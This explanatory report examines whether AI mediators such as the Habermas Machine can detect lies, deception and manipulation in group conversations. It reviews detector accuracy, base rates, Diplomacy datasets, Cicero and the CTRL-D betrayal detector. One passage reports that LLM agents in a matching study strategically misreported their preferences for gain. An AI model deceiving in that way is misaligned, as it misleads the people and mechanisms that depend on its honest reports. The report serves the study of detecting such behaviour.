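# Can an AI mediator reliably detect deceptive or competitive behaviour in a shared conversation?

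## What would an AI mediator have to detect, and how accurate would it need to be?

An AI mediator is a system that acts as an intermediary in a shared conversation, summarising, rewriting, selecting or proposing on behalf of all the participants. The participants are usually people, but they can also be AI agents. *Habermolt* (2026), for example, explores delegating group deliberation to AI representatives, because following a long discussion takes more attention than many people can spare.

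AI mediation systems already do several jobs. *A Framework for AI-Supported Mediation in Community-based Online Collaboration* (2025) surveys online dispute services, including Rechtwijzer in the Netherlands, which gathers each side's stance and priorities and recommends solutions, and SAMA in India, which analyses case data and predicts outcomes. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Yang and Nyarko (2026) had a language model interview the buyer and the seller of a web domain separately after they had struck a deal, and then propose better terms to both. Both sides accepted the new terms in 87% of pairs.

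A mediator that reads every message could also filter the conversation by withholding, rewriting or giving less weight to contributions based on what it judges them to be. This might keep a liar's false statements from reaching the rest of the group. Such filtering depends on a detector, meaning any person, program or model that labels a message or participant as deceptive or not. The detector usually has little information. The mediation systems in *A Framework for AI-Supported Mediation in Community-based Online Collaboration* rely mainly, and often only, on participants' stances and the content of the discussion.

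### The Habermas Machine

Researchers at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine to help small groups find common ground on political questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, the German theorist who held that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) reports experiments with 5,734 participants in the United Kingdom.

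The groups typically had five members, who never spoke to one another. Each member spent five minutes writing a private opinion of 10 to 200 words. A large language model then drafted sixteen candidate "group statements", each meant to be something the whole group could endorse. A second, smaller model took one member's opinion at a time and predicted how much that member would agree with each candidate. This gave a predicted ranking of all sixteen for every member.

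The system then combined the predicted rankings in a simulated election. It used the Schulze method, which compares candidates pair by pair and prevents near-copies of a statement from splitting its vote. The winner became the system's output. The researchers repeated this process to produce several statements, which the real participants ranked. The participants then wrote critiques of the top-ranked statement, again in private. The system used these critiques, the original opinions and the top-ranked statement to write revised statements, which the participants also ranked. Finally, they chose between the original top-ranked statement and the top-ranked revision. Each question took about fifteen minutes.

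Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators were not professionals, but the researchers had trained them and offered them a bonus. The critiques also increased the weight given to minority opinions, which made up 29% of the average divided group. Their weight rose from 0.29 in the first statements to 0.36 in the revised ones.

But every step depends on what participants say they think. An insincere opinion would affect the process twice before anyone cast a real vote. The first model would use it to draft candidate statements, and the second would use it to simulate that participant's ballot. An insincere objection at the critique stage could also influence the result, because revised statements tend to move towards the people who objected.

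Tessler and colleagues, who designed the machine, wrote in 2024 that organisers must take steps to ensure that users come prepared to contribute in good faith. They acknowledged that the machine cannot check facts, keep a discussion on topic or moderate it. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), which much the same team first presented at a workshop in April 2025, says more directly that the machine "assumes that individuals sincerely input their preferences". If participants misrepresent their opinions for strategic reasons, the group statement may miss the true common ground. The paper also warns that some people may learn to steer the result by using the system repeatedly, even if they have no theory of how it works. It calls for red teaming (deliberate attempts to break the system) and for research into how to detect insincere input.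 It also mentions ways of encouraging truthful participation, and says some voting rules might help.

The 2026 paper leaves open whether people would deliberate in good faith once real political stakes were involved. There is a little evidence about strategic misreporting by AI participants from another setting. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) had AI agents rank the partners they wanted under several assignment rules. Under one rule, the Boston mechanism, a participant can gain by misreporting, and agents that misreported got partners they preferred to those they would have had if everyone had told the truth. Those agents knew everyone's preferences. A member of a Habermas Machine group sees nobody else's opinion, so it would be harder to work out which lie would help.

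### Lies, deception, manipulation and competition

"Insincere input" is too vague a target for a detector. Even lying to others has no universally accepted definition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*. This section uses working definitions, and an imagined budget meeting helps to distinguish them. The heads of four departments at a small museum have to divide a $200,000 surplus. They write to one another in a shared channel, where an AI mediator reads the messages and drafts the split.

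The museum's head of exhibitions has a quote of $40,000 for new lighting, but she writes that the cheapest quote was $60,000. This is a lie, a statement the speaker believes is false and makes so that the hearer will believe it. If she had misread the quote, her message would still be false, but she would not be lying. A fact-checker with access to the museum's files could show that the figure is wrong, but would need more evidence to show that she knew.

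The head of education correctly writes that school visits fell by a fifth after last year's cut to his budget. He leaves out that two of his largest partner schools closed the same year, because he wants his colleagues to blame the cut. Deception means intentionally causing or maintaining a belief that the deceiver thinks is false, whether by lying, omission or misleading emphasis. On the common definition, omission can't be a lie because a lie requires a statement, as an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains. A detector that checked every sentence in his message would find nothing wrong. It would need information about the closed schools and about his reason for not mentioning them.

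Manipulation is influence that works by exploiting a weakness or bypassing a person's judgement, and it may use only true statements. Suppose the head of marketing knows that the head of education is new, on probation and afraid for his job. Ten minutes before the deadline she writes to him, "The director always notices who holds up the budget." If the director does, the message doesn't deceive him, but it works on his fear and gives him no reason to think the budget split is a good one. A colleague with a secure job would read the same sentence as a mildly annoying reminder, so a detector would have to know something about the recipient as well as the text.

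The head of conservation asks for $90,000, says she will reject anything below $70,000, and adds that if someone has to lose out, she would rather it were education. Her behaviour is competitive, in the sense that she pursues her own gain at another participant's expense, but it is honest because she means everything she says.

There is a good case for not filtering her message, because a mediator needs to know what people want, and how badly, to find a deal. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) describes disputes as situations in which each side has competing goals as well as shared interests. In its experiment, a buyer and a seller quarrel over a refund, two hostile reviews and an apology, and each side's preferences are expressed as 100 points spread over these issues. The more the two allocations differ, the more room there is for a trade.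 A buyer who cares mostly about the refund can drop his review, and a seller who cares mostly about the review can pay the refund. A mediator that filtered out selfish demands would lose the information it needs to find such a trade. In the museum, the conservation head's floor of $70,000 is probably the most useful number anyone has supplied.

Research on mediation treats competition as ordinary conduct. *PROMEDIATE* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) simulates negotiations in which the parties follow one of three conflict styles: competing, avoiding or accommodating. Competing parties take firm positions and put their own interests first. In the hardest setting, which used competing parties, a mediator designed around social and emotional cues raised a measure of group consensus by 10.65%, against 7.01% for a generic mediator. It did this by joining the conversation and did not need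 to remove anyone's demands. Language models played all the parties, so the result is weaker evidence of how people would respond. Yang and Nyarko tested a mediator with people. In 73 of 75 deals, it left the price the two sides had haggled over unchanged and added other terms around it.

Competition and deception are not always easy to tell apart. Negotiators have sensible reasons to withhold information. Yang and Nyarko point out that both sides share the gains from disclosure, while only the person who discloses risks being exploited. A buyer who needs a web domain in time for a product launch, for example, will keep quiet about the date. Yang and Nyarko also cite a standard result in bargaining theory, in which buyers offer less than the item is worth to them and sellers ask for more than it is worth to them. A buyer who would pay $80,000 but opens with an offer of $50,000 asserts nothing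 about her limit, and an experienced seller will not read the offer as if she did. But she would be lying if she said, "I cannot go above $50,000." A filter that could not distinguish these two messages would flag a good deal of normal bargaining.

Political discussion has the same problem. Tessler and colleagues observe that in ordinary deliberation some people adopt extreme views to increase their influence. A person who pretends to hold an extreme view is lying about his opinion, but he might submit the same paragraph as someone who really holds it and is just arguing for what he wants.

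### Scoring a detector

Suppose, for simplicity, that the mediator looks only for lies. Measuring its accuracy requires ground truth, meaning an independent record of who was deceiving. If 50 of 1,000 messages are lies, and the detector catches 80% of the lies but also flags 10% of the honest messages, it will raise 40 correct flags and 95 false ones.

| Measure | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
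| Base rate | Share of all messages that are lies | 50 / 1,000 = 5% |
| Recall | Share of lies that the detector flags | 40 / 50 = 80% |
| False alarm rate | Share of honest messages that the detector flags | 95 / 950 = 10% |
| Precision | Share of flagged messages that are lies | 40 / 135 ≈ 30% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall, from 0 to 1 | ≈ 0.43 |

So about seven in every ten flags fall on an honest message. The reason is that honest messages outnumber lies by nineteen to one, and a small fraction of a large group can easily exceed a large fraction of a small one. In general:

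precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

Accuracy, the share of all messages labelled correctly, hides the problem. Our detector labels 895 of the 1,000 messages correctly, or 89.5%, but a useless detector that never flagged anything would score 95%. F1 is less misleading because it is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays low when either one is low.

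To reach a precision of 90%, the detector would need a much lower false alarm rate. Catching more lies would barely help. With perfect recall and the same false alarm rate, it would raise 50 correct flags and 95 false ones, a precision of only 34%. For 40 correct flags to make up 90% of the total, the detector could raise only between four and five false ones among 950 honest messages. This is a false alarm rate of about 0.5%, roughly one-twentieth of the original 10%.

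These figures all depend on the base rate. The 5% here is an assumption, and a mediator would not know the true rate for its conversation. If half of the messages were lies, the same detector, with the same recall and false alarm rate, would have a precision of 89% and an F1 of 0.84. If one message in a hundred were a lie, its precision would fall to about 7%. A score from a test set with equal numbers of lies and honest messages can therefore be correct and still be a poor guide to how the detector would perform in a meeting where most people are honest most of the time.

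Better models help with rare categories. In *Can AI Gauge Deliberative Quality?*, Puschmann (2026) notes that highly skewed labels often impair automated text classification, but reports that large language models still identified subtle qualities of debate reliably. He then applied the best-suited model to 64,223 German-language comments about climate change on X. He measured qualities such as civility, humour and storytelling, which a careful reader can find in the text, but the text doesn't show whether the head of exhibitions believed her own figure. A better model can also lower the false alarm rate, but precision will still depend on the base rate.

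### Errors over a whole conversation

The false alarm rate per message also understates the chance that a group will see a false flag. If a much better detector had a false alarm rate of 1%, and its errors were independent, the chance of it flagging none of the messages in an honest 200-message discussion would be 0.99^200, or about 13%. The chance of at least one false flag would therefore be about 87%. Even at a false alarm rate of 0.5%, which gave 90% precision above, the chance would be about 63%.

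The accuracy required also depends on whether the detector labels messages or people. Suppose five participants each sent 40 of those messages, and the mediator labels anyone with a flagged message a deceiver. At a false alarm rate of 1% per message, each honest participant has about a one in three chance of getting that label.

The assumption that errors are independent is probably wrong, because a detector that misreads one person's way of writing is likely to misread it again. Tessler and colleagues raise a similar concern about the part of the Habermas Machine that predicts preferences, since language models may be less accurate for people who communicate most naturally in non-standard English or another language. If errors cluster in this way, more conversations will have no false flags, but the false flags that do occur will fall repeatedly on the same few people, which is arguably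 worse.

### What the mediator does with a flag

A detector with 30% precision may still be useful, depending on what happens after it flags a message. Let p be the probability that a flagged message is a lie, B the benefit of acting on a lie, and C the harm of acting on an honest message. Acting on a flag is worthwhile, on average, when pB > (1 − p)C, or equivalently when p > C / (B + C).

Suppose the mediator silently deletes flagged messages, and the group thinks losing an honest message is nine times as bad as stopping a lie is good. Then p has to exceed 90%. Now suppose the mediator instead sends the head of exhibitions a private note asking her to attach the lighting quote. If she was honest, she loses a minute. If the group thinks that is a third as bad as catching a real lie is good, p need only exceed 25%, and our mediocre detector would be accurate enough. These ratios are invented,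 and people will disagree about the right ones. But hardly anyone would choose the same ratio for a private question and a silent deletion, so no single level of accuracy can count as "reliable" for both.

In Hale and Gratch's experiment, a small language model read the dispute and rated from one to ten whether the mediator should step in. Only a rating above seven prompted a larger model to write a message. Raising that cut-off would reduce unnecessary interventions, but the mediator would miss more cases where it was needed. The mediator looked for problems such as personal attacks, deadlock and unreasonable demands, not lies. When it stepped in unnecessarily, the disputants could ignore its message.

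*Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication* (2026) recommends that a mediator offer light interventions, such as a summary or a clarified term, which the team can accept, defer or dismiss. It also recommends letting participants review, revise or withhold the mediator's version of their private input before the group sees it. Both measures make errors less harmful, because someone who knows about a mistake can correct it.

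Silent removal takes that chance away, and it would be especially hard to notice in a procedure like the Habermas Machine's, where participants never see one another's opinions. If a filter dropped one of five opinions, the other four members could not tell. Its author might notice that the group statement ignored her point, but she could not tell whether the machine had discarded her opinion or she had lost the vote. She could complain in her critique, but the filter might drop that too.

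Participants could also exploit the filter itself. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) proposes a checklist for judging how much decision-making power a democratic process can safely hold. The checklist covers whether the process is vulnerable to strategic behaviour and manipulation, and separately covers false claims, including false claims of manipulation. For example, a department head who wants a rival's message removed could accuse her of lying to try to sway the detector.

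An AI mediator that silently removes messages would need to be very accurate. If a group accepts at most a 5% chance of losing any honest message in a discussion with 200 of them, the mediator's false alarm rate can be no higher than about 0.026%, or one in every 3,900 honest messages.

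## How well can lies be detected from words alone?

Unaided people have a false alarm rate far above 0.026%. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled research in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying, with no training or special aids. They correctly classified 61% of truths, a false alarm rate of 39%, and 47% of lies, for an average accuracy of 54%. Guessing would usually score 50%, because about half of the statements in such experiments are lies.

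At these rates, people wrongly call 39% of honest statements lies. If a mediator had the same error rates, only about 6% of its flags would be correct at the 5% base rate assumed earlier, which is barely better than flagging messages at random.

### Why people miss lies

People might be bad at detecting lies because they look for the wrong signs, or because there are few good signs to find. Training could fix only the first problem. Hartwig and Bond tested both explanations in *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), a set of four meta-analyses, and concluded that the main problem was that the signs are weak. This fits an earlier meta-analysis by DePaulo and colleagues, *Cues to Deception* (2003), which combined 1,338 estimates of 158 possible cues and found that many had little or no discernible link to lying.

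Even the apparently strong cues may be weaker than published results suggest. In a small study, a weak cue will usually reach statistical significance only if chance makes it look strong. If journals favour significant results, the published average will be too high. *Lessons From Pinocchio* (Luke, 2019) used simulations to argue that this process may have greatly inflated many reported effects.

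Levine, a communication researcher and prominent critic of cue-based lie detection, also blames statistical models that fit one dataset too closely and are never tested on new data. For example, in Leanne ten Brinke's research on public appeals by people who may be murderers, a combination of facial expressions, fewer words and tentative language predicted truthfulness with 90% accuracy. The result did not replicate when she tried the combination on new cases, according to UBC Magazine's *Why spotting a liar can be harder than you think*.

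Levine considers the number of details probably the best-documented cue to deception. Liars give fewer on average, but this is of limited use for judging one message because the amount of detail also varies so much between people and topics. If the museum's head of conservation writes two lines about everything, a mediator can't judge her honesty from her brevity.

Levine's truth-default theory holds that people miss lies because they presume others are telling the truth. They consider deception only when something prompts them to, such as an obvious motive to lie, a contradiction or a warning from a third party. This explanation does not depend on people being bad at reading faces or sentences. Presuming honesty usually serves people well because most messages are honest.

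On this theory, people detect lies mainly through evidence from outside the message, such as documents, witnesses, knowledge of the situation or a confession, often long after the lie was told. Colleagues of the head of exhibitions would be more likely to catch her by ringing the lighting supplier than by studying her phrasing. Levine (2018) notes, however, that people across cultures believe liars avoid eye contact and act nervous. The philosopher Peter Graham argues in *Deception detection research* that research has refuted the folk theory that liars give off signs that make them easy to catch in real time.

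### How a text classifier works

A computer might still do better than people by adding up many weak cues. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers collect statements labelled truthful or deceptive, convert each into a list of numbers, train a model to predict the labels from the numbers, and then use the model to classify other statements.

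The simplest numbers are word counts. Some programs count individual words and short phrases. Others use a dictionary to calculate what share of a text's words fall into categories such as first-person pronouns or negative emotion. A basic model called logistic regression then multiplies each number x by a weight w and adds up the results:

probability of deception = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ))

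Training adjusts the weights and the constant b until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. If the deceptive examples use "honestly" more often than the truthful ones, that word will tend to get a positive weight. This method can pick up habits of wording, but counts of single words ignore order, so they are the same for "Marketing owes education money" and "education owes marketing money".

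A language model represents words in context, so it can distinguish those two sentences. Researchers can fine-tune the model by training it further on statements labelled truthful or deceptive. It can then learn subtler patterns of phrasing and structure, but it can also learn any accidental difference between the two sets of examples.

The third approach is to ask a large language model in plain English whether a statement is deceptive. The prompt may include a few labelled examples ("few-shot") or none ("zero-shot"). A prompted model can use general knowledge, so it might flag a contradiction, or flag $60,000 as a suspicious price for a small museum's lighting. But like the other classifiers, it has no access to the $40,000 quote in the exhibitions office.

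### How accurate are classifiers?

Loconte and colleagues combined results from 3,653 classifiers from 25 years of research. The estimated average accuracy was 74.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. This is much better than unaided people, but about the same as trained people who score statements by hand. Fine-tuned models of the type that preceded today's large language models were 3.5 percentage points more accurate than simpler statistical models. Large language models, which researchers mostly used by prompting, were 1.2 points less accurate than the simpler models.

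Suppose a mediator used a classifier that correctly identified 74.4% of lies and 74.4% of honest messages. If 5% of messages were lies, its precision would be about 13%. In an entirely honest discussion of 200 messages, it would flag about 51. The earlier example of a private note asking for the lighting quote required a precision of only 25%, which this classifier would reach only if at least one message in ten were a lie.

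The classifiers in the meta-analysis also performed poorly when the classes were unequal in size. When 90% of the statements belonged to one class, their predicted accuracy was 83.6%, lower than the 90% a program would score by always choosing that class.

The ground truth behind the average is also uncertain. Only about 12% of the research reports used tasks that let researchers verify each statement, such as describing an object or a video. In about 26%, the researchers inferred who was lying from indirect evidence, such as court decisions or human raters' impressions. These labels may be wrong, and a classifier trained on raters' impressions may learn what sounds dishonest to people.

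Miah, Anika and colleagues, in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, a 2025 conference paper, tested large language models on three well-known collections:

- 121 clips from real trials, with labels based largely on the verdicts
- 320 recordings of people who had instructions to lie or tell the truth about someone they liked or disliked
- 1,600 hotel reviews, half of them fake

They later added a collection of phone reviews. The table gives the percentage of texts or transcripts that each model classified correctly. Guessing would score about 50% throughout.

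| Model in the tests by Miah and colleagues | Trial clips | Instructed lies | Hotel reviews | Phone reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, zero-shot | 67.6 | 52.4 | 58.5 | 64.2 |
| GPT-4o, best few-shot result | 79.6 | 55.7 | 74.5 | 64.4 |
| Llama 3.1, fine-tuned | 69.6 | 57.7 | 92.3 | 73.4 |
| Gemma 2, fine-tuned | 75.2 | 66.6 | 90.3 | 73.6 |

The trial results look fairly good, but with only 121 clips, differences of a few points mean little. Verdicts are also risky labels, because a truthful defendant whom a jury wrongly convicted would count as a liar. The labels are much more reliable for lies that people were instructed to tell, and GPT-4o did little better than chance on those.

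The models' explanations showed that they often mistook vagueness for a sign of lying, as many people would. In the recordings of instructed lies and truths, Llama cited vagueness in 16 cases and called all 16 speakers deceptive, but 11 were telling the truth. One speaker had said that friends stopped seeing someone "just because the, that whole reason", but honest people also talk like that. Requiring explanations didn't reliably improve accuracy, and it lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on hotel reviews from 68.4% to 64.2%.

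### Why a high score can mislead

The most impressive scores in the table, the fine-tuned models' results of over 90% on hotel reviews, are probably also the most misleading. Paid crowdworkers wrote the fake reviews, while the genuine ones came from sites such as TripAdvisor. A classifier could therefore do well by learning how crowdworkers write, without learning anything about lying.

Soldner, Kleinberg and Johnson (2022), in *Confounds and overestimations in fake review detection*, ran an experiment to measure this effect. They asked smartphone owners on Prolific, a site that recruits research participants, to write truthful or deceptive reviews of their phones. Other participants wrote fake reviews of phones they did not own. The researchers also collected Amazon reviews from verified buyers, which they assumed were truthful, and matched them to the Prolific reviews by phone and rating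 as far as they could.

When all the reviews came from phone owners on Prolific, so that only truthfulness differed, the classifier was 60% to 70% accurate. When the truthful reviews came from Amazon and the deceptive ones from owners on Prolific, accuracy rose to between 84% and 87%. The classifier did almost as well at separating Prolific reviews from Amazon reviews when both sets were supposedly truthful. Prolific participants used the word "smartphone" more often, for example.

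The phone reviews in the table come from the part of this experiment in which only truthfulness differed. The fine-tuned models were about 73% accurate on these reviews, compared with more than 90% on the hotel reviews. The source of the text may not explain the whole gap, because the products and the amount of training data also differ. Still, the hotel reviews are an unreliable basis for claims about lie detection, and about a quarter of the reports that Loconte and colleagues reviewed used them.

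A mediator's classifier could make the same kind of mistake with topics or people. If most of the lies in its training data were about money, it might flag honest messages about money. If the lies came mainly from a few people, it might learn those people's style instead of signs of lying.

### Training on one kind of lie and testing on another

A mediator would rarely have examples of labelled lies from its own group, so it would have to rely on a classifier trained on texts from elsewhere. Velutharambath and Klinger (2023) examined how well this works in *UNIDECOR*, which brings together 14 English-language collections, including reviews, opinions, interviews and games. They fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on each collection and tested it on all the others. For most collections, the model trained on a collection did better on texts from that collection than on texts from the others.

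A model trained on the hotel reviews had an F1 of 0.76 on another set of reviews, and a model trained on that set had an F1 of 0.66 on the hotel reviews. Both figures are less impressive than they look because F1 has no fixed chance level. Half of the hotel reviews are fake, so a program that flagged every one of them would score 0.67. For the other set, the paper's text and table differ on whether 70% or 30% of the reviews are deceptive, so flagging everything would score either 0.82 or 0.46.

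Scores were lowest on two collections from the online strategy games Mafia and Diplomacy, where F1 fell to zero even though accuracy reached 77% and 95%. Those accuracy figures match the shares of truthful texts in the two collections, so a model that never flagged a lie would score the same. The Diplomacy collection is one of the closest to a mediated conversation, because players negotiate in private messages.

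Velutharambath and Klinger also looked for verbal cues that consistently indicated deception across the collections and found none. In eight of the 14 collections, for example, "I" was more common in the deceptive texts, although earlier research had suggested that liars say "I" less often to distance themselves from their lies.

Loconte and colleagues found a smaller average loss of 4.7 percentage points when researchers tested a classifier on a different dataset. But that average can include pairs of quite similar datasets. They also cite research in which classifiers fell to chance on a new type of lie, such as when a model trained on false opinions was tested on false statements about intentions. Nobody may know which of these results applies to a mediator's group.

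### Lies inside mostly true accounts

Most of this research is on statements that someone made up entirely. In a budget meeting, a lie is more likely to be one false figure in an otherwise true message. Loconte and Kleinberg (2025), in *When lies are mostly truthful*, built a dataset of such embedded lies. Each of 1,042 participants wrote a true account of something that had happened to them, such as a car accident or a job interview, and a version with lies added to gain some advantage. They then marked the false parts.

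One participant described how a car had hit hers at a junction. In the deceptive version, which she wrote as if to claim more compensation, her mother had badly hurt her leg while shielding the dog. Most of the story stayed the same. On average, the deceptive accounts contained five lies, which made up about a third of the words.

This is an unusually fair test because each person wrote about the same event twice, so a classifier could not succeed just by recognising the writer or the topic. The best model, a fine-tuned Llama 3, was 64% accurate, compared with 50% for chance. Simpler methods scored between 55% and 62%.

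Loconte and Kleinberg also tried a classifier that had been 79% accurate in earlier research on fabricated statements. It was only 56% accurate on the new dataset and labelled 65% of the deceptive accounts as truthful. They argue that the embedded lies caused the drop, because the classifier still labelled 76% of the truthful accounts correctly. This is plausible, but a classifier that tended to label unfamiliar text as truthful would produce the same pattern.

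### AI-assisted writing and newer models

The participants in that experiment were not allowed to use AI assistants, but a mediator could not assume the same of people in an ordinary conversation. Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, found that AI rewording can remove the cues a trained lie classifier relies on. This could happen even if nobody were trying to evade detection. If everyone used an assistant to tidy their messages, truthful and deceptive messages might have much the same style. If only some people did, a classifier might treat the use of an assistant as a sign of honesty or dishonesty.

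None of these accuracy figures comes from the strongest models available in late 2026. Miah and colleagues tested models from 2024, and Loconte and colleagues searched for research only up to March 2025. Newer models may be better at detecting implausible claims or contradictions between distant parts of a long conversation, but a plausible and consistent lie might still contain no sign they could detect.

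## Does detection improve when words can be checked against actions?

A mediator that could compare words with actions might detect deception better than a text classifier, because a lie that leaves no sign in its wording may still show in what the liar does next. If an ally promises to guard a border and then marches across it, the mediator can see the contradiction without analysing the promise's wording.

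Most of the evidence comes from games that people play by talking to one another. Researchers can compare what each player said with what the game's rules and software show the player knew and did. Players also lie for their own reasons, whereas participants in laboratory research usually lie because a researcher told them to.

### Diplomacy and its recorded lies

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players each run a European power just before the First World War. A player wins by capturing 18 of the board's 34 key cities, called supply centres. Each turn, the players first negotiate, mostly in private pairs, and then submit written orders that all take effect at once. The game uses no dice. The larger force wins a battle and ties go to the defender, so a player who wants to advance often needs a neighbour's army to support the attack.

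The rules don't require players to keep their promises. Game theorists call such promises cheap talk because the sender gives up nothing by making them and isn't bound by them, and the recipient can't check them at the time. But once the orders take effect, the recipient finds out whether the promised support arrived.

*It Takes Two to Lie* (Peskov et al., 2020) introduced a dataset of 17,289 messages from 12 games. Senders recorded whether each message was a lie, and recipients recorded whether they suspected one. Although the game is famous for betrayal, senders labelled only 842 messages, or 4.9%, as lies.

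The senders' labels are unusually good ground truth because they record what the sender believed, which an outsider can rarely know. They also separate lies from broken promises. A player who sincerely promises support, changes her mind overnight and attacks has betrayed her ally but has not lied. But the labels depend on players being candid with the researchers.

Other players' suspicions are a much worse guide. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) reports on 24 games of Diplomacy that people played alongside Cicero, an AI agent from Meta that plays about as well as people do. The human players thought that 14.4% of the messages they received from Cicero were lies. But when the researchers compared promises with moves, people had broken their commitments more often than Cicero had, so a mediator that relied on the players' suspicions would have monitored the more dependable party.

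Wording alone is not much help either: these are the Diplomacy messages on which F1 fell to zero in the previous section.

### What changes before a betrayal

A player might still give something away over many messages. In *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal*, Niculae, Kumar and colleagues (2015) looked for warning signs in 145,000 messages from 249 online games. They used the players' orders to identify friendships, which required repeated acts of mutual support over at least three seasons of game time. A friendship ended in betrayal if at least two hostile acts, such as invasions, followed. They paired each betrayal with a similar friendship that lasted, and analysed only messages from before the final friendly act, when the victim still suspected nothing.

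The eventual betrayers were more positive and slightly more polite than their victims, but they talked less about future plans. In one exchange, Germany proposed a joint campaign. Austria called it a perfect plan, thanked Germany warmly, and then invaded Germany.

These differences are real but small. A classifier that used them could tell friendships that ended in betrayal from lasting ones with 57% accuracy, compared with 52% by chance. A second classifier, applied only to the friendships that ended in betrayal, identified the last season before the break with an F1 of 0.31. Flagging every season would have scored about 0.25, since 14% of the seasons were the last before a break.

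Over a whole friendship, betrayers were the more polite partners, but they became less polite as the attack approached. A mediator would need to know how close the betrayal was before it could interpret a sudden increase in politeness.

Niculae and colleagues point out that their classifier anticipated betrayals that skilled players had missed, but the comparison is unfair to the players. The study included only victims who had kept cooperating until the end, which excluded anyone who saw an attack coming and acted on it. The researchers didn't expect high accuracy. If there were a reliable way to spot betrayal, players would use it and betrayals would hardly ever succeed.

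### How CTRL-D checks a proposal

The 2015 classifier deliberately ignored the board. *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents CTRL-D, a detector that uses the board and takes four steps to look for proposals that are "too good to be true".

First, a program converts a message into explicit orders. If Russia writes that it will move an army from Ukraine to Galicia and asks Turkey for support, the program extracts the move Russia promises and the support it wants from Turkey.

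Second, CTRL-D estimates what different combinations of counterfactual moves (moves nobody has made yet) would be worth to each player. It takes these estimates from Cicero, which used reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) to learn how good a position is likely to turn out.

Third, CTRL-D calculates three numbers, which the researchers named after the stages of a confidence trick. Let r\* be the move the sender requests from the recipient, and r the move the recipient would otherwise make. Let s\* be the move the sender promises, and s a move the sender might make instead. V_R and V_S are the estimated values to the recipient and the sender.

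bait = V_R(r\*, s\*) − V_R(r, s\*)

switch = V_R(r\*, s\*) − V_R(r\*, s)

edge = V_S(r\*, s) − V_S(r, s)

The bait is what the recipient would gain by agreeing if the sender kept the promise. The switch is what the recipient would lose by agreeing if the sender broke it. The edge is what a sender who intended to break the promise would gain if the recipient agreed.

The Russian proposal comes from a real game, and Russia's player labelled it a lie. The values below are invented, on the assumption that Russia's alternative is to attack Turkey.

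| Turkey's move | Russia's move | Value to Turkey | Value to Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports Russia | Keeps its promise | 50 | 55 |
| Follows its own plan | Keeps its promise | 40 | 42 |
| Supports Russia | Attacks Turkey | 20 | 60 |
| Follows its own plan | Attacks Turkey | 35 | 45 |

The bait is 50 − 40 = 10, so the offer looks attractive. The switch is 50 − 20 = 30, so Turkey would be badly hurt if Russia attacked. The edge is 60 − 45 = 15, so an attack would go better for Russia if Turkey had agreed to help.

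In the fourth step, a language model called BERT converts the message's wording into numbers. A small neural network uses these numbers, along with the bait, switch and edge, to label the message as deceptive or not.

CTRL-D compares the promise with moves Russia might make, not the move it eventually makes, so Turkey could get a warning while there was still time to change its orders. But the three numbers measure opportunity for betrayal, and an honest ally often has the same opportunity as a dishonest one because most alliances expose each side to the other.

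The formulas also omit a comparison that seems important, between Russia's payoff from attacking and its payoff from keeping its word. In the table, Russia gets 60 from attacking and 55 from keeping its word. If keeping its word were worth 70, Russia would have no reason to attack, but the bait, switch and edge would be the same.

### How well does CTRL-D work?

Wongkamjan and colleagues trained the classifier on fewer than 2,000 of Peskov's messages and tested it on another 1,000, of which 80 were lies. They compared it with the classifier Peskov's team published in 2020 and with Llama 3.1 8B, a language model prompted in two ways.

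| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL-D | 0.950 | 0.238 | 0.380 |
| Peskov and colleagues' classifier | 0.263 | 0.171 | 0.207 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, judging each message directly | 0.095 | 0.551 | 0.161 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, comparing promised and predicted orders | 0.147 | 0.065 | 0.090 |

CTRL-D flagged 20 messages and was right about 19. In the other, Germany promised Russia not to interfere with a manoeuvre and kept its promise, even though it could have gained in the short term by breaking it. A detector that measures opportunity can be expected to make this kind of error.

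One false flag among 920 honest messages is a false alarm rate of about 0.11%. That is well below the 0.5% maximum for 90% precision in the earlier example, but about four times the limit for silent deletion. One error is also too few for a reliable estimate, and with so few flags, the true precision could plausibly be as low as 75%.

The researchers wanted to maximise recall, so that they could prompt players to think twice about suspicious offers. Their detector instead rarely flags anything, but is usually right when it does. This may be more useful to a mediator than high recall.

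It is harder to say how much of the improvement comes from checking words against possible actions, because the main comparison doesn't include the same classifier without the bait, switch and edge. Some of the gain could come from BERT or from the choice of training messages.

The comparison with Llama is weaker still. When Llama judged messages directly, it flagged 45.5% of them with a precision of 0.095, barely above the 0.08 expected from random flagging. Its prompt did include information about actions, namely the board and the orders that Cicero expected from the sender. But Llama tended to treat any difference between the promised and expected orders as a lie, even though a Diplomacy player usually has several sensible moves. It also misread some orders, and in one case flagged an honest French offer of support because it mistook France's expected orders for an attack on Germany.

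Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, so its failure is weak evidence of what a current frontier model could do with the same board and messages. A fair test would give a frontier model the same 1,000 messages.

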